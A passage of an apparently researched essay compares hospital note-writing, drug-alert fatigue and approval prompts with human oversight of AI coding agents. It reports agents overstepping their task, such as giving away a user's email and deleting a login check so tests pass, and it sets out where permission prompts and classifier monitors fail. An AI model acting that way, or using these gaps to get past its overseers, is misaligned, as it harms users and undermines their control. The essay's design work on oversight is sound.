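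Kahn and colleagues did not test whether readers found more errors in the shorter notes. If a doctor wrongly leaves out a result as irrelevant, the next reader has to open the laboratory results to discover the mistake. The prompt also began with a prewritten sentence stating that the author had reviewed all of the day's results, which a busy doctor could leave in without reviewing them.

Templates can make omissions easier to notice than they are in free text, because a missing key point leaves an empty field. *Standardized Neonatal ICU Progress Note Template and Feedback System* reports that a standard template, combined with repeated audits and feedback, raised the documentation of seven key points from 35% to 81% in a newborn intensive care unit.

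Another option is to change the order of the note. The traditional SOAP format starts with what the patient reports (subjective) and what the clinician finds (objective), then gives the assessment and plan. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* explains that this order follows the author's reasoning from raw data to a decision. A colleague who reads the note later often wants the decision first, so the APSO format moves the assessment and plan to the top.

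Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues note that APSO has become more popular, and advise each organisation to standardise on one of the two formats. They also recommend using collapsible sections, linking to some data instead of pasting it, and including only the "Impression" paragraph from scan reports. These suggestions are sensible, but the three neurologists did not test them on readers.

Putting the plan first would probably reduce scrolling more than it would change what doctors read, because the doctors in the eye-tracking study already spent most of their time on the plan when it came last. It could even make errors harder to find, because the data that contradict the plan would be further down. In the note that still listed an MRI as planned after it had been done, a link from that line to the patient's scans would probably help more than moving it to the top.

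### AI summaries of medical charts

Doctors often have too little time to read a patient's record, even when the notes are well written. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took over seven minutes on average to read and absorb a simulated patient's notes, while a standard appointment with a British family doctor lasts ten minutes. Software companies now offer summaries written by language models, but readers can't tell from a summary what it omits. An agent's closing message has the same problem.

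*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected written comments from ten doctors on 147 summaries produced by a tool built into Epic's EHR. Positive feedback was most common, with 71 instances. There were 46 reports of missing information and five of invented or incorrect information. One summary did not mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it summarised. Another described a patient's narrowed heart valve as moderate when the cardiology note had called it severe.

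The test took place in 2024 with a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, which could sometimes read only two notes for a summary. Newer models can read far more text at once, so they should avoid many of the omissions caused by that limit. A larger limit would not have fixed the transplant summary, because the model had already received the relevant note. The 46 reports are probably an undercount, since a doctor can report an omission only after learning the missing fact elsewhere.

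Other studies have also found more omissions than inventions. Kahl and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which 47 of 100 AI summaries of emergency visits left out clinically relevant information. They also cite a 2025 study of 450 AI-written clinical notes, in which Asgari and colleagues found rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions.

Those rates are per sentence, and the notes contained 12,999 sentences, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. About 190 sentences therefore had invented content, or roughly two for every five notes. The clinicians who checked them judged that 44% of the inventions could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

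Links to sources should make such errors easier to check. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues tested summaries for heart failure patients in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025). Each summary was built around a fixed list of what doctors need to know about the disease and ended with references to the original notes. Eight doctors answered 19 questions about each patient, sometimes with only the EHR and sometimes with a summary as well.

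The doctors took 9.5 minutes per patient and answered 87% of questions correctly with the summary, compared with 10.3 minutes and 88% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for about 70% of the questions. Those who used it more finished faster, but they chose when to use it, so the summary may not have caused the difference. Seven of the eight doctors expected the summaries to save them time. Some asked to see a statement's source by hovering over it instead of scrolling to the bottom.

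A trial in outpatient clinics found a similar gap between clinicians' impressions and the time measured. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* reports that 55% of clinicians said the summaries saved them time, but time spent reviewing charts fell by 18 seconds per visit, which was not a significant change. Clinicians who had previously spent more than 3.4 minutes per visit reviewing charts saved 49 seconds, which was significant.

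### A one-page review sheet

The evidence so far favours a list of requirements and assumptions, linked to the log, over a narrative of what the agent did. The example below is an invented run of the aquarium task, with invented prices, but it contains some of the errors from the first Magentic-UI study. The family has two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and plans four visits.

1. Search the web for aquarium prices.
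2. Open the website of a ticket reseller.
3. Read the ticket prices: adults pay $40 on Saturdays and $32 on Tuesdays, and children under four enter free.
4. Search the page for a youth price, with no result.
5. Open the aquarium's membership page, leaving the box for Washington residents empty.
6. Close a cookie notice.
7. Enter the user's email address in a newsletter form that covers the page.
8. Read the price of a family pass: $260.
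9. Scroll down the page.
10. Calculate (2 × $40 + $30) × 4 − $260 = $180.

The agent then reports, "Annual passes would save your family $180." Its review sheet might look like this:

| Part | Item | Result or effect | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not found | Ticket price for the five-year-old; the agent used $30 | Each $1 of error changes the saving by $4 | Steps 4, 10 |
| Irreversible action | Gave the user's email address to a mailing list | The task did not call for this | Step 7 |
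| Assumption | Every visit is on a Saturday | On Tuesdays the saving would be $116 | Step 3 |
| Assumption | The family lives outside Washington | Effect unknown | Step 5 |
| Assumption | The reseller charges the same as the aquarium | Effect unknown | Step 2 |
| Requirement | Tickets for two adults | Found: $40 each | Step 3 |
| Requirement | Ticket for the two-year-old | Found: free | Step 3 |
| Requirement | Pass for the whole family | Found: $260 | Step 8 |
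| Requirement | Four visits | Included in the calculation | Step 10 |
| Not shown | Web search, cookie notice, scrolling | None expected | Steps 1, 6, 9 |

The unresolved items come first because a reviewer may stop reading after a few lines. The column of effects helps the reviewer decide what to check. If the five-year-old's ticket costs between nothing and the adult price, the family saves between $60 and $220. So the family should buy the passes if the other assumptions are right, but shouldn't count on saving exactly $180.

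The sheet shows values such as "Found: $40 each" instead of green ticks, so the reviewer can compare them with step 3 rather than trust whoever added a tick. The user, or software separate from the agent, should write the requirements before the run begins. Otherwise the agent could leave out a requirement it failed to meet.

The harness can fill in some irreversible actions from the log, as it could for deleted folders in coding sessions, but others depend on what the user wanted. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose end-of-session clean-up could delete data that the user wanted to keep. For each such decision, the paper records the decision, its effect, what the user needs to confirm, and the smallest set of log entries that supports the finding. That is a good format for this row of the sheet, although software that selects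 the decisions will miss some.

Nobody has tested this sheet, and it would need changes for other kinds of work. For the auth.ts run, a list of requirements based on the developer's request would have one item, that the failing tests now pass, and the log would support it. The developer didn't ask the agent to make sure the code kept rejecting expired logins, because it would not have occurred to them that it might stop. A sheet for code also needs a row for behaviour that the agent removed, with a link to the deleted lines and a note of whether any test covers them.

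## Deciding when to interrupt a person

A review sheet is useful only once somebody opens it, which may be hours after the run. If an agent is about to delete a customer's files, someone needs to know beforehand, so the software may have to interrupt a person. But each interruption takes time, and too many may lead people to dismiss later ones unread. Hospital software has interrupted doctors with drug warnings for decades, and doctors dismiss most of them.

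### How a medication alert works

When a doctor orders a drug, the EHR compares the order with the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, using rules that the hospital wrote or bought from a vendor. If a rule matches, the EHR shows an alert. An interruptive alert is a window that halts the doctor's work until they change the order or override the alert, often with a reason picked from a list. A passive alert is a line of text or an icon that the doctor can ignore without clicking anything.

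The rules for drug allergy alerts often cover much more than the drug on the patient's allergy list. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes a hospital in Alabama where an order for codeine triggers an alert if the patient's allergy list includes codeine or morphine, which is in the same class. Some alerts link drugs from different classes that have a similar structure. Only 9.7% of the hospital's allergy alerts in 2023 were for the exact drug on the patient's list.

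Even counting overrides can be difficult. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied passive alerts in a Seoul emergency department, where some doctors removed an order after an alert and then entered it again. The researchers counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours. The log recorded 182 alerts as heeded, but doctors had overridden at least 155 of them. An agent's log could mislead in the same way if a developer rejects a command and approves the same command ten minutes later.

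### How often doctors override alerts

Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts in older research, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%, in 23 studies.

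Drug-allergy alerts have some of the highest override rates. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) puts the rate for current systems above 90%, although one of the largest studies in the review found that 81% of 158,023 alerts were overridden. In the Alabama hospital, doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts.

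A reviewer who read every alert carefully and never made a mistake would still override most of them if real dangers were rare. Override rates this high can therefore occur without alert fatigue, which many researchers blame for them.

### Why a perfect reviewer would dismiss most alerts

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. An alarm catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It therefore produces 9 real alerts (0.9 × 10) and 99 false ones (0.1 × 990).

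share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 99) = 8.3%

A perfect reviewer would dismiss the 99 false alerts, which is 92% of the total. The rate depends mainly on how rare harm is and how often the alarm flags harmless actions:

| Harmful actions per 1,000 | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Total alerts | Overrides by a perfect reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 108 | 92% |
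| 10 | 100% | 10% | 109 | 91% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 19 | 52% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 101 | 99% |

A reviewer who acts on nine of the 108 alerts at random, without reading any, has the same 92% override rate as the perfect reviewer. The perfect reviewer stops all nine of the harmful actions that the alarm caught, while the random one usually stops one or none (the average is 9 × 9/108 = 0.75).

An override rate therefore can't show whether reviewers are paying attention. To find out, someone has to work out which alerts in a sample the reviewers should have acted on.

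### How often the override was right

In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors, pharmacists or nurses typically went through patients' records and judged whether each override was appropriate. The results varied widely:

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
| --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 43.9% to 88.8% |
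| Kidney function | 27% to 87.5% |
| Risk to older patients | 14.3% to 57% |

One study in the review found only 12% for kidney alerts, below the range that Poly and colleagues give. Doctors were usually right to dismiss allergy alerts, but often wrong to dismiss alerts about older patients. A hospital that tracked only its overall override rate would not know which of these alerts doctors were wrongly dismissing.

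The Seoul study closely resembles the invented example. Its reviewers judged 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, so a doctor who judged every alert correctly would have overridden the other 92.7%. The real doctors overrode almost the same share, 92.9%, but their overrides included 15 of the 28 relevant alerts.

Park and colleagues also judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. That figure is reassuring only because irrelevant alerts were so common and dismissing one counted as appropriate. The sample came from 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, so other alerts may be more useful. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant, and less on whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

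Other studies find that few alerts call for action. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, and in those cases the doctor had not acted. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists gave doctors a second chance to catch mistaken overrides by recommending a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and doctors accepted about four in five of those recommendations.

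An appropriate override doesn't prove that the doctor read the alert. The most common reason for overriding allergy alerts in Alabama was "Interaction noted, will take precautions," at 42.8%, but doctors there told Masud and colleagues that they often expected the alerts and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. A doctor who does this will usually be right to override, because most of the alerts are false.

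*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, found that alerts improved prescribing in eight of 13 randomised trials. Ten of the trials did not report whether patients benefited.

### Workload, repetition and falling response

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians get so much information, much of it useless, that they struggle to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer it has been in use. An organisation should cut useless alerts if the cause is overload, but could redesign old alerts to look new if the cause is desensitisation.

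One study used records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City between 2010 and 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines or diabetes tests, and 326,000 drug alerts.

Clinicians who saw more patients were about as likely to accept reminders as those who saw fewer. But the likelihood of accepting a given reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it about the same patient that year. Repeats made up 26% of the typical clinician's reminders and 32% of their drug alerts.

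If adding a reminder causes the acceptance rate to fall by 30%, one more reminder can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose clinicians accept 20% of reminders when they get three per visit, which is an average of 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the rate would fall to 14%, and they would accept an average of 0.56 per visit.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per visit |
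| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 0.49 |

The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit.

Accepting fewer reminders could also cause clinicians to receive more repeats. If a clinician ignores a reminder about a flu vaccine, for example, the software may show it again at the next visit. The study compared clinicians with one another and did not change anyone's alerts, so it can't separate the two explanations.

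To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked responses to six new reminders and found no steady decline. Six is a small sample, however, and an earlier study they cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The results for drug alerts were less clear, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left the rate little room to fall. Nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, but they still accepted only 0.9%.

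### Ranking alerts by severity

If an EHR shows every warning in the same red box, a doctor has to read each one to find out whether it matters. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one hospital displayed alerts differently by severity. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% at that hospital and 10% at the other.

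Doctors accepted all of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 34% at the second. This isn't a fair test of ranking alerts, because the first hospital's software blocked the order in those cases. The moderately severe alerts are more informative. Doctors accepted 29% of these at the first hospital and 10% at the second. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, though, since nobody assigned the displays at random.

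Ranking alerts by severity doesn't always have much effect on whether clinicians accept them. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of outpatient prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than others. In the teaching hospital with the 88.2% override rate, every alert was in the "very severe" category, and nearly half concerned the same combination of two kinds of blood thinner. Many alerts were false because the software checked for interactions over too long a period or ignored the patient's test results. Doctors also need to know how likely an interaction is in a particular patient, which a severity label doesn't show.

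*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people at a Boston hospital where most alerts were unranked. Clinicians accepted that alerts about serious dangers would often be wrong and did not mind having to respond to them before continuing. They wanted less important alerts to be quieter and less frequent.

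### Removing and rewriting poor alerts

In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) in Tennessee asked its clinicians to help clean up its alerts in a programme called Clickbusters. McCoy, Russo and colleagues describe the method and results in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*. The hospital had 419 alerts, which fired 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted 9.1% of the interruptive alerts.

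Each volunteer picked an alert, studied when it fired and who dismissed it, read the clinical evidence, consulted some of the people who received it most often, and proposed a change. Points and prizes, including a "golden mouse" trophy, encouraged volunteers to take on the most burdensome alerts. The programme's sponsors or the relevant clinical committees then decided whether to accept the recommendations, according to VUMC (2022).

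In two rounds of about three months, 24 volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. They changed 42, turned off 10 and left 32 alone. Afterward, alerts fired 71,227 fewer times a week, a drop of about 15%. One unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of these, more than half. The volunteer who found it was a primary-care doctor with no certification in building alerts.

McCoy and colleagues counted how often alerts fired, but did not measure whether clinicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts or whether removing alerts harmed any patients. Most of the original firings were passive, so although firings fell by 71,227, interruptions may have fallen by less.

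A few alerts also caused much of the trouble at the Mayo Clinic, where 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023 (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*). The worst one warned staff that nobody had verified a patient's home medications. It fired 303,166 times, and staff took no action 99% of the time. One cause was that it appeared when doctors opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished checking it. The alert was accurate, but the doctors were not supposed to act on it yet.

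Alerts can also get worse without anyone changing them. In April 2023, overrides of a Mayo alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply. Technical staff found no fault in its logic and no recent change to it, but the hospital had ended universal masking around the same time.

Removing alerts is difficult because the people who asked for them seldom want to lose them. Staff at the Boston hospital met monthly to review alerts with very low acceptance rates, usually 1% or less, and retired at most two a month out of thousands. Staff said committees feared missed warnings more than false ones and ordered new alerts after safety incidents or new regulations. The hospital's information systems staff mainly checked whether an alert fired as designed, while clinicians cared whether it changed a patient's treatment.

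### Suppressing alerts that history contradicts

In the Alabama data, 70% of allergy alerts were for drugs the patient had previously received. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had received the drug after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts safely.

The lower figure is the better starting point. If a patient received a drug only before staff recorded the allergy, that dose may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose shows only that someone gave the drug, and the researchers presumed the patient had tolerated it. They also worked from old records and did not turn off any alerts.

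Doctors' responses don't help identify which alerts are safe to remove. They overrode 98.9% of alerts for patients who had received the drug before and 98.8% of alerts for other patients. If the hospital had suppressed the first group, it would have shown 71,357 fewer alerts, but doctors would still have overridden nearly all the rest. The hospital would also have lost 718 of the 1,074 alerts that doctors accepted, and nobody knows how many of those 718 prevented a reaction.

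More selective software may do better. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, describes a prototype that combines previous tolerance with written descriptions of the patient's reaction. The prototype was more accurate than ordinary rules when tested on invented patients.

### Passive alerts are easy to ignore

A hospital could avoid interrupting clinicians by putting its warnings in a corner of the screen. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this approach at three of VUMC's neurology clinics. When a statistical model estimated that a patient had a raised risk of attempting suicide, the software showed the clinician either a pop-up window or a line in the patient's summary panel. Hovering over the line opened the same window.

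Clinicians decided to assess the patient's risk in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and 12 of 307 with the passive line (4%). This is strong evidence that the interruption itself made the difference, because both groups had access to the same information. The alert applied to only 8% of clinic visits, so it might have less effect if clinicians saw dozens of pop-ups each day.

Clinicians documented an assessment in only 63 of the 121 visits where they had clicked that they would assess the patient. No patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or suicidal thoughts in the following 30 days, so the trial can't show whether the extra assessments prevented harm.

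*Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* reports a smaller but still large difference in treatment for sinusitis. While the alert ran invisibly in the background, 7% of patients received the best treatment, and 30% did after it began to interrupt clinicians. Clinicians typically took seven seconds to acknowledge it. Prescribing may have changed for other reasons between the two periods.

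People often prefer alerts that don't interrupt them, even though these work less well. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, a usability study, some clinicians liked passive alerts because they could deal with them later. But seven of the 12 did not quickly notice the passive alert, and many said they missed such alerts or put them off and forgot them. A "remind me later" button isn't an easy compromise either. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports that postponing an interruptive alert saved clinicians no time compared with completing it, partly because the alert came back.

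### Rules for agent notifications

The clinical evidence supports interrupting people rarely, and only for things that matter. A rough test is to compare the expected benefit of an interruption with its cost. It is worth interrupting someone if:

chance the alert is real × chance the person recognises the fault × cost of the harm > cost of the interruption

Suppose an interruption takes two minutes, the person recognises half of the real faults, and a deleted database takes 20 hours (1,200 minutes) to rebuild. Interrupting the person saves time on average if more than one alert in 300 is real (2 ÷ (0.5 × 1,200)). For an untidy code comment that takes four minutes to fix, interruptions would save only as much time as they take, even if every alert were real. This calculation omits the effect of each false alarm on how the person responds to the next alert, so a sensible threshold is somewhat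 higher.

This is why irreversible actions justify interrupting a person even if nearly all of those alerts are false. These actions are also uncommon. At the rate in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, a developer who supervises ten coding sessions a day would get about two such alerts a day.

Actions outside the agent's scope should also trigger an interruption, because they may mean that the agent has misunderstood its task or that someone has hijacked it. The software can recognise these actions only if the scope is written down before the run, as a list of the folders, accounts and internet addresses the agent may use. In AISI's cyber test, an alert about unexpected network traffic exposed the misbehaviour.

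An agent can also usually wait, which a patient in an emergency department often can't. The harness can hold a deletion until the developer finishes what they are doing. The clinicians in Boston said they clicked through alerts that arrived while they were rushing to enter orders, so a short delay may lead to a better decision. If an action is already under way, such as a connection to an unapproved address, the software should interrupt the developer at once.

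Everything else can go into a batch for the person to review at a set time. The edit that deleted the expired-login check belongs in a batch because the developer can reverse it until the code goes live. People forget passive alerts like these, so each batch needs a deadline, after which the software interrupts the batch's owner. The software should also combine repeats, so that 14 requests to install the same package appear as one line with a count.

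For a company that runs a login service, the settings might look like this (the owners and dates are invented):

| Event | Delivery | Owner | Next review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion of data with no backup | Hold the action and interrupt | Head of operations | 1 March |
| Connection to an unapproved address | Interrupt at once | Security lead | 1 March |
| Removal of lines from login code | Batch; interrupt if unread an hour before release | Lead developer | 1 June |
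| Repeat of an action the developer already allowed | Weekly count | Lead developer | 1 June |
| Reading a file in the project folder | No notification | None | None |

The fourth row is like suppressing an alert because the patient tolerated the drug before. It is reasonable only if the command and its target are both the same as before and somebody checked that the earlier action did no harm. An earlier approval is not enough, because it may have been a careless click. Irreversible actions should never qualify.

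A new alert should first run silently, as alerts do at the Boston hospital for up to a month. If it would have fired 60 times a day, its owner can narrow it before anyone learns to ignore it.

The owner must have the authority to change the alert or turn it off, and should not need permission from whoever asked for it. At each review, the owner should look at how often the alert fired, how often it changed what happened, and whether the agent's work has changed since the last review. They should also ask a colleague to judge a random sample of the dismissed alerts. If the colleague finds no mistakes in a sample of 30, up to about 10% of all dismissals could still be wrong (3/30, by the rule of thumb for samples with no errors).

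A low acceptance rate is a good reason to examine an alert but not enough to remove it. An alert that fires 300 times a year and prevents two lost databases has an acceptance rate below 1%, and the company should keep it. Batched alerts can expire on the review date unless the owner renews them, which avoids the Boston hospital's problem of alerts that nobody will retire. If the owner of an alert about irreversible actions misses the date, the alert should stay on and the reminder should go to the owner's manager.

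## Making an approval a real decision

Some interruptions are requests for permission, and the agent waits until a person approves or refuses. The log records the same approval whether the person thought about what the command would do or just pressed Enter to get back to work. Anthropic has tested how often people refuse a command they should refuse, and hospitals have tried several ways of making doctors think before they confirm an order.

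### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier instead of the user reviews the agent's riskier actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the change with data on how people had handled permission prompts.

Users approved 97% of the prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, because harmful commands are rare. For example, OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that the company's coding agent referred to it in a sample of internal work. Many users had arranged to see fewer prompts, which is better evidence of impatience. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and these rules were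 often broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts.

To find out whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

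Testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. But developers do describe losing interest. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. A third of the 107 said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about the requests at first, but the agent kept asking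 for similar things and "after that, I stopped caring." Nearly half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%, although that rate comes from different people.

Anthropic tested its own product and reported the results in an article announcing the product's wider release. The comparison would favour the classifier if Anthropic chose the kinds of commands that the classifier's rules already covered.

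The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a careless approval. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and a paid study is a good example. A developer with three weeks of unsaved work in the folder would probably read more carefully, but the experiment can't show how much more.

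The experiment also doesn't include a false-alarm rate, so software that blocked every command would have scored 100%. An earlier test makes it unlikely that excessive blocking explains the 89%. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a previous version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's staff. But it also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went further than the user wanted, so the 89% may not carry over to the faults agents actually commit.

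Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, the model judged that 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The share was 2.4% in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

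### What the person added

The published totals are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier caught the same commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053 (137 + 6 + 800), or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. To stop those six additional commands, a company would have to bring back all the prompts that auto mode removes.

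Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%. If they had caught 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16, bringing the combined total to 90.5%. The commands that got past the classifier were therefore probably harder for people to recognise too.

The result would be much worse if the person could overrule the classifier. If the software had sent every command the classifier blocked to the tester for a final decision, and the testers had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have approved 800 of the 937 dangerous ones. The combined system would have stopped 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13%. This is close to a worst case, because testers would presumably pay more attention to a prompt with a warning than to an ordinary one.

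In a similar test, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In one version, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People approved those seven actions 46% of the time, compared with 40% in a version where they had to decide on all 18. Filtering out the routine requests did not make people stricter with the rest.

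Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Most people accepted an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but few let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling.

People who approved every action themselves blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. They answered only 18 prompts and should have refused over a third of them. Each prompt described the action in ordinary language, including the amount of money or the recipient. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these helped.

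A third version let people set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Some members of this group joined later, without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three versions.

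Users know what they meant, which a classifier has to infer. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined from the set of 52, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the classifier counted this as consent to overwrite the code's shared history. The prompt "Did you ask for this?" would make better use of what the user knows than one that leaves them to work out whether a command is dangerous.

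### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of permission prompts, perhaps because plans are easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that products give people the most information when asking about plans and file edits, and the least in the far more common prompts that show a raw command on a single line. The command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reported problems analysed in that paper.

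A plan also comes at a better time than a permission prompt, which may be the fortieth the developer has seen that afternoon. The developer sees the plan at the start of a job, while they still remember what they wanted and before the agent has done work that a refusal would waste.

But the gap might have little to do with attention. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists three answers a user can give when Claude Code presents a plan. Two approve it, and the third is "No, keep planning", after which the user tells the agent what to change. Someone who likes the plan but wants one more test added has to choose the third. Anthropic does not define what it counted as a rejection, and if it counted these requests, many of the 39% were ordinary edits.

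Repeated drafts would also raise the rejection rate. A developer who sends a plan back once and approves the second version has rejected half the plans they saw. If developers eventually approved a plan for every job, a rejection rate of 39% would require an average of only about 0.64 rejections per job (0.39 ÷ 0.61).

Plans may also give users good reason to reject them more often. A plan contains many choices a user could reasonably want to change, while most commands list files or run tests. Developers who ask for a plan may also be more careful or have harder tasks. To separate attention from these other causes, a study would have to put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others. Anthropic put its dangerous commands only in prompts, so we can't conclude from the 39% that people notice danger in plans.

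An older experiment gives some reason for doubt. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Letting people change the plan and guide its execution helped them repair faulty plans, but made the plans worse in some tasks. It also didn't help them judge when to trust the outcome, possibly because wrong plans looked plausible. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so bad plans are rarer, but they may not be easier to spot.

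Approving a plan also doesn't settle what the agent will do, since agents often change course. For the auth.ts job, the plan might have been to run the tests, find the cause, fix it and run the tests again. Any developer would approve that. The agent would decide to delete the expired-login check only during the third step.

Checkpoints during the job could help with this. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared them with the usual practice of confirming only at the end. Salerno and colleagues report that its 48 participants preferred the checkpoints. The harness could place a checkpoint wherever the agent departs from the approved plan, for instance when it edits a file the plan did not mention.

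### Re-entering the patient's identity

Doctors who have several patients' records open sometimes order a drug for the wrong patient. Developers can similarly approve a command for the live database when they think it is for the test copy. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of making clinicians check that they had the right patient, in a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions.

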